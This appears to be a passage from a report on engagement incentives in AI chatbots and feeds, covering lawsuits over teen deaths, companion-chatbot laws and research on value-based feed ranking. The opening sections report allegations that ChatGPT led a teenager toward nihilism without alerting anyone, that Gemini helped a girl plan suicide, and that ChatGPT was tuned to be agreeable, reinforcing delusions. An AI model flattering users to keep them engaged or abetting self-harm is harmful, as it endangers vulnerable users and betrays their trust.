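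The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, sued OpenAI that October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years. The family alleges that ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism over his last months, and that nobody alerted them after he mentioned ending his life 23 days before he died. If the account is right, less use might not have prevented his death, but a warning to his parents might have. Google faces a similar claim that its Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

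OpenAI disputes that it has a general duty to warn. In lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada, it argued in November that courts should not hold it to the standard of psychotherapists, who must report a patient's credible threats of violence (Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026)).

State governments have made the incentive to prolong use part of their case against OpenAI. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young people, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers launched in August. Geo News'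 *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that the states have not yet proved their allegations in court.

Oregon followed with a lawsuit on 17 November, seeking at least $2 billion and accusing OpenAI of adding features "designed to hook users". According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026), the complaint quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that people rely on ChatGPT too much and that this "feels really bad". His remark supports the claim that the company knew about the reliance, but not that it designed ChatGPT to cause it. Oregon also cites a test by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which the teenage version of ChatGPT offered no source of help in response to 25% of more than 200 prompts that called for one.

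### Character.AI

Megan Garcia brought the best-known case about emotional reliance on a chatbot against Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on a character based on *Game of Thrones* and withdrawn from his family, and that the company did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026) that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The parties did not disclose the terms. Garcia's case ended without a trial, and the agreement did not establish the cause of Setzer's death.

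By then Character.AI had decided to stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It acknowledged that people had raised questions about how teenagers should use the technology, but did not admit that its chatbots had harmed anyone.

In December a new company, Smirks and Pangs, won an auction for the app with a bid worth about $32 million. A Delaware judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Character.AI had warned that it would close the platform unless it received a suitable offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). People who rely on a character for company can therefore lose it for reasons unrelated to them.

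Users may also lose control of what they told a chatbot. According to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, 42 state attorneys general oppose the sale. Infobae reports that the states want the court to exclude at least the most sensitive data, since some chats describe self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Character.AI says that the sale will not include data from accounts of users under 18, and that adults' chats must be transferred with the app so that people can keep their characters.

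### The FTC inquiry and laws on companion chatbots

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The answers about engagement could reveal information missing from OpenAI's public statements, such as whether usage figures influence training. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

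New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and to remind users that they are not talking to a person at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. It also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts, requires a reminder every three hours to take a break for users the company knows are minors, and lets people harmed by a violation sue.

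Both laws address crises more directly than reliance. A reminder after three hours would never reach someone who talks to a companion for twenty minutes every night instead of seeing friends, or even someone who spent Character.AI's average of two hours a day in a single conversation. An earlier draft of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques for increasing engagement, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill. A company can therefore comply with the final version and still train its chatbot to keep adults talking for as long as possible.

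## Ranking feeds by what people value

Changing a system's objective is a more direct remedy than time limits and break reminders, which leave the objective unchanged. Researchers have tried this mostly with feeds, ranking posts by signals they hope reflect what users, or society, would want better than clicks and replies do.

### Adding up values instead of actions

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the weighted sum that X uses but change its terms. Each term concerns a value that the post expresses, from Schwartz's list of 19, instead of an action the viewer might take. The method has three steps:

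1. GPT-4o reads the post's text, images and links, along with definitions of the values and two examples rated by the researchers. It rates the post on each value from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed).
2. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. A positive weight asks for more of the value and a negative weight asks for less.
3. The system calculates a score for each post and puts the highest first. Posts with equal scores keep the order X gave them.

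score = Σ (weight of value *i* × the post's rating on value *i*)

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same three posts in their feeds, and both leave 16 of the 19 weights at zero. Ana sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.25 and tradition to −0.5. Ben sets caring to 0.25, achievement to 0.5 and tradition to 1.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Tradition | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
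| Neighbours cook for a sick family, as their village always has | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 |
| A colleague announces her promotion and thanks her team | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 0.25 + 3 = 3.25 |
| A family prepares for a centuries-old festival | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0.5 + 6 = 6.5 |

Ana sees the neighbours first and the festival last. Ben sees the festival first, then the neighbours, then the promotion. The ratings do not depend on the viewer, so a platform would only need to rate each post once, whereas X's model makes new predictions for every viewer.

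The scale doesn't distinguish posts that ignore a value from posts that attack it, because both get a 0. If Ana also gave tolerance a weight of 1, a post sneering at immigrants and a photo of a sandwich would both score 0 on tolerance, so the weight wouldn't separate them. She could push the sneering post down only through another value it expresses, such as dominance.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked the model's ratings against 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's ratings differed from the people's average by a mean of 0.95 points, while one person's ratings differed from the average of the others by 1.07. This comparison slightly favours the model, because the average used to judge it includes one more person and is therefore less noisy. The model did worse than individual people on the values of stimulation, hedonism and achievement.

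An error of one point can change the order when scores are close. If the model rated the neighbours' post 1 for tradition instead of 2, Ben's score for the post would fall to 2.5 and the promotion would move ahead of it. A human rater could easily give the lower rating too, since people often disagree about which values a post expresses, so there may be no correct order for posts with close scores.

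### Whether users can recognise the result

In the first experiment, 141 US users of X answered a questionnaire about their values. A browser extension then collected up to about 270 posts at a time from each person's For You feed. Participants saw two feeds of 20 posts side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they held strongly. They were asked which feed contained more of that value and chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

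Participants recognised some values much more easily than others. They identified the feed ranked by caring in 89.7% of trials, but the feed ranked by independent action in only 62.0%. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some values are harder to explain, and that X's feed may already contain plenty of posts about novelty and independence, so ranking by those values changes the feed less.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could move only one slider, some up to five, and others all 19. People who changed one value recognised their own feed in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for people who changed more than one. Recognition did not fall significantly further as people changed more values. The team compared one value with several only after looking at the data, and a planned test for a steady decline found nothing significant. The drop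 is still plausible, since a post can score highly on a combination of values without being a clear example of any of them.

Recognition is a low bar. It shows that the sliders work roughly as labelled, which users cannot take for granted with existing feeds, but not that people prefer the result. They could easily recognise a feed full of caring posts and still find it tedious to read.

The team also compared the value-ranked order with X's order in 188 feeds from the 47 people who could use every slider. They used Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of posts the two orders rank the same way. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.06, so the two orders agreed on about 53% of pairs, hardly more than the 50% expected from random orders.

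Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The near-zero correlation is not enough to support this. Ranking the posts by length would probably give a similar correlation, and X had already chosen every post in the pool, so its algorithm may have reflected users' values in that selection. The result does show that ranking by values changes X's order substantially. The new feeds contained much more about caring, tolerance and other concern for people and nature, but only slightly more about achievement and status.

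### Other signals

Researchers have tested several other signals. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets users choose from a longer list of values. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) asks users what they want while they scroll. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment that limited the influence of extreme users on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings intended mainly to reduce political hostility.

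| Signal | What users saw | Enjoyment | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 selectable values (Alexandria) | Some interviewees noticed a clear change | 10 of 12 interviewees preferred the full list to a shorter one | Not measured |
| Reflections while scrolling (Compass) | 49.3% of videos matched users' requests, against 20.3% with manual controls | Users felt more in control | The study set the length of sessions |
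| Limits on extreme users (Bluesky) | Less toxicity and outrage than with engagement ranking | Higher after the election than with engagement ranking | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
| Bridging and related signals (five rankings combined) | More constructive, surprising or news posts, depending on the ranking | Slightly worse experiences (−0.038 standard deviations) | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20 and X +0.32 minutes a day |

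Platforms themselves use satisfaction surveys more than any other signal. Surveys record a user's opinion of a particular post, whereas value ratings describe only the post. For example, someone who cares about nature can say in a survey that another photo of a dying reef was not worth their time. Ranking by predicted survey answers helped Facebook reduce views of misinformation, though such predictions are often weak.

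### A longer list of values

Schwartz's list has no entry for humour, factual accuracy or spam. Kolluri and colleagues combined six lists of values from general psychology and from studies of recommender systems and online communities. They cut the combined list from 145 values to 78 by dropping those that a single post cannot express, such as control over the recommender, and merging those that usually appeared together. A language model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 for each value the user has selected, and a browser extension reorders the feed within five to ten seconds. In a check of 12 values, the model agreed with people 81.2% of the time about whether a post expressed a value.

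In an experiment with 257 people, 44 received the full list of 78 values and the others received one of the six shorter original lists. People given a short list containing "equality" set its weight to 0.50 on average, but people with the full list set it to 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with the full list replaced it with more precise values, such as tolerance or compassion. They may also have given each value less attention, since on average they adjusted nearly half of the 78. Participants were paid to try the tool, and few people would do so much work for a feed they browse casually.

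Both teams warn that users could shut themselves into a value echo chamber. Values correlate with political views, so someone who gives tradition a weight of −1 may unintentionally remove many conservatives from their feed. Milli and colleagues' stated-preference timeline contained fewer posts from the other political side, but breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts prevented this. A platform could apply a similar correction to values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user can move a value from its usual level in the population, which would override some of what users asked for but stop them from filtering out opposing values completely.

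### Asking people while they scroll

Sliders require users to know what they want and to remember to update the settings. Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, lets users set their preferences gradually as they watch. If a user watches several clips of video games and then dislikes one, it offers to create a preference to avoid such videos. If it cannot determine whether a video about human culture fits a request for science facts, it prompts the user to clarify. It also periodically summarises what the user has been watching.

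Compass then has to change what YouTube's algorithm recommends. When fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match a request, it searches for suitable videos and watches and likes them in a background tab. Because the algorithm responds to revealed preferences, Compass creates false evidence of one to match the user's stated preference. If this does not work quickly enough, it inserts videos directly. It also removes the kinds of videos the user wants to avoid.

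In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to open a settings page to change or reapply their preferences. Compass users revised their preferences 11.50 times on average, and the others 0.14 times, or once in total. One person forgot that the settings page existed. Compass users spent 58.7% of their viewing time on videos they had asked for, compared with 21.0% for the other group. The two groups' feeds were about equally varied.

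These are large differences, but Barua and colleagues recruited the 15 participants through personal contacts. The revisions may also explain part of the difference. If a user widens "science facts" to include history, more videos count as matching even if the feed stays the same. The study found no significant difference between the groups for videos that users wanted to avoid, so it offers little evidence that Compass would help someone whose main problem is a type of video they cannot resist.

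### Limiting the most extreme users

Showing fewer posts from the small number of people who write most of the toxic ones can also improve a feed. The Bluesky experiment randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and one was chronological. The third, "diversified extremity", ranked very frequent posters lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

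Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. It also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and its users judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts.

According to Northwestern University, William Brady, who led the study, said the results challenge the assumption that reducing toxic content must spoil the experience. Users of the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed, which supports his view, although this finding applies only to the period after the election. A secondary summary of the *Nature* paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, reports that users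 found the posts themselves slightly less enjoyable. Both findings can be true, because people may enjoy using a calmer platform even if no single post is very exciting.

The researchers built the engagement feed to imitate those on larger platforms, and X's own algorithm might have produced different results. The diversified feed made three changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much limiting frequent posters contributed. Participants had also agreed to use Bluesky in certain ways for eight weeks, according to the study's supplementary information, so their continued use is weak evidence that ordinary users would stay.

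### Posts that appeal to both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on opposing sides would value. Some versions favour posts that both sides approve of, and others favour posts with qualities that may help opponents understand each other, such as curiosity and compassion. Stray and colleagues tested both kinds, along with two other approaches, on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension changed their feeds on all three platforms for up to six months, starting in September 2024. The last column shows the effect on an index of affective polarisation, in standard deviations.

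| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied their stereotype | Not significant |
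| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, and the combined effect was −0.027, which would move someone from the 50th percentile of hostility to about the 49th. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

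This is only modest evidence for bridging. Diverse Approval, the version closest to the original idea, had no significant effect by itself, and Add News is not a bridging method. The version that worked also moved hostile posts down, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X, but its effect was not statistically distinguishable from that of the version that only promoted constructive posts. Diverse Approval used a language model to stand in for the average Democrat and the average Republican, and such models tend to exaggerate how closely people's attitudes follow their ideology.

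Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but they note that news is often unpleasant and that these two rankings may have displaced posts people cared about. A feed can therefore be better for society by the researchers' standard but slightly worse for its users. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and moved toxic ones down did not significantly worsen users' experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

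The extension worked only on desktop computers, although people mostly use social media on their phones. Changing every feed could therefore have a larger effect, particularly if politicians and journalists began to write more constructively. They might also learn to write posts that merely look constructive to a language model. If a platform rewarded compassion, a campaign could attack its opponents by telling a touching story about their victims. Value ratings would then be another proxy objective, and publishers would adapt to them as they did to Facebook's points for comments.

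### Controls that platforms already offer

Platforms have begun to let users state some preferences directly. In 2025 TikTok introduced sliders for topics such as sport and travel, and later added one for AI-generated videos. In December 2025 Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for Reels, its short-video feed. The feature shows users the topics Instagram has inferred they like and lets them add or remove some. In February 2026 Threads, Meta's text-based network, began letting people write a public post that starts "Dear Algo", asking to see more or less of a subject for three days.

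These controls all deal mainly with topics. A user can ask for more posts about football, but not for football posts that are free of contempt for the other team's supporters. But topics are easier to understand than Schwartz's values, and a person who wants fewer videos about dieting needs a topic control.

Barua and colleagues cite earlier research showing that users seldom press buttons such as "not interested", and often overlook or forget settings pages. On platforms with custom feeds, only a small fraction of users ever build one, though Bluesky users can also subscribe to feeds built by others. People may stop pressing a button because it seems to do nothing, so low use does not prove that they are happy with their feeds. Earlier research found that negative feedback on YouTube had limited effect, and one person interviewed by Kolluri and colleagues complained that a single mistake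 brought an unwanted topic back.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, meaning it does not use personal data to predict what a user likes. Without profiling, TikTok's For You feed shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. Other platforms may offer a chronological feed of followed accounts.

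Such an option is useful only if people can find it and keep it. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ruled that Facebook and Instagram had to make the choice easy to find and had to save it, instead of returning Dutch users to the profiled feed. Meta said it would appeal.

Even a convenient option of this kind removes one signal without replacing it with a better one. In the Bluesky experiment, people with the chronological feed saw less outrage than people with the engagement feed. On Facebook in 2020, a chronological feed reduced incivility but showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. A feed of popular videos is still based on engagement, but on that of other users. The law protects people who do not want a platform to profile them, but it does not ensure that the feed they get instead serves their values.

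### Who would set the weights

A platform or a government could use value ranking to promote its own values. It would only have to set rule conformity to 1 and independent thought to −1 for everyone, and users who never saw the weights might not notice. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Bridging raises a similar concern because it aims to change how people feel about their opponents. Someone who believes the other party is dangerous may not want a feed that makes them like that party more.

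No feed is neutral, as supporters can point out. X's engineers already decide how much a reply counts towards a post's ranking, and this affects which values spread even if nobody intended it to. But an unintended bias is less alarming than a deliberate one that a government can adjust before an election. The obvious safeguard is to let users set and inspect their own weights.

The safeguard is weaker because this takes effort. If most people never touch the sliders, the default determines what they see, and someone has to choose that default. A platform could base each person's default on a questionnaire. But in the slider experiment, the weights people chose had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their questionnaire answers, which suggests that many people want a feed that differs from their general values. The platform could instead infer the weights from behaviour, but that would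 bring back the problem of revealed preference. Either way, it would hold a record of each user's values and could often use it to guess their politics.

### Re-ranking what engagement has already selected

Platforms have a financial reason to reject any ranking that reduces use. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people on X from a chronological to a ranked feed increased their engagement, and people on Facebook spent less time there with a chronological feed. But the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested changed daily use by less than half a minute on each platform on average, and use of X rose. X's feed was therefore probably not holding people's attention as well as it could, and a platform may be able to improve its feed without losing much use. However, Diverse Approval reduced time on X, while the other four rankings appeared to increase it.

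The losses were probably small in part because these rankings kept much of what an engagement system had already picked, and those posts were likely to interest the user in any order. Two of the rankings only reordered the system's posts, while the other three replaced political posts or inserted news. But a method that only reorders posts, as value ranking did in the experiments, cannot add more posts that express the values a user chooses. If X supplies 250 posts and only two express concern for nature, a user who gives that value a weight of 1 and leaves the rest at zero will see those two at the top, followed by the other 248 in X's usual order.

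A platform could remove this limit by using values when it first selects candidates from all recent posts. The user might then get twenty good posts about nature, or twenty worthy posts from strangers that they scroll past. The experiments cannot show which would happen, because outside researchers have no access to the full pool. Their small effects on use show how much use a platform would lose by adjusting an engagement-based feed, but not how much it would lose by building one on a different signal from the start.
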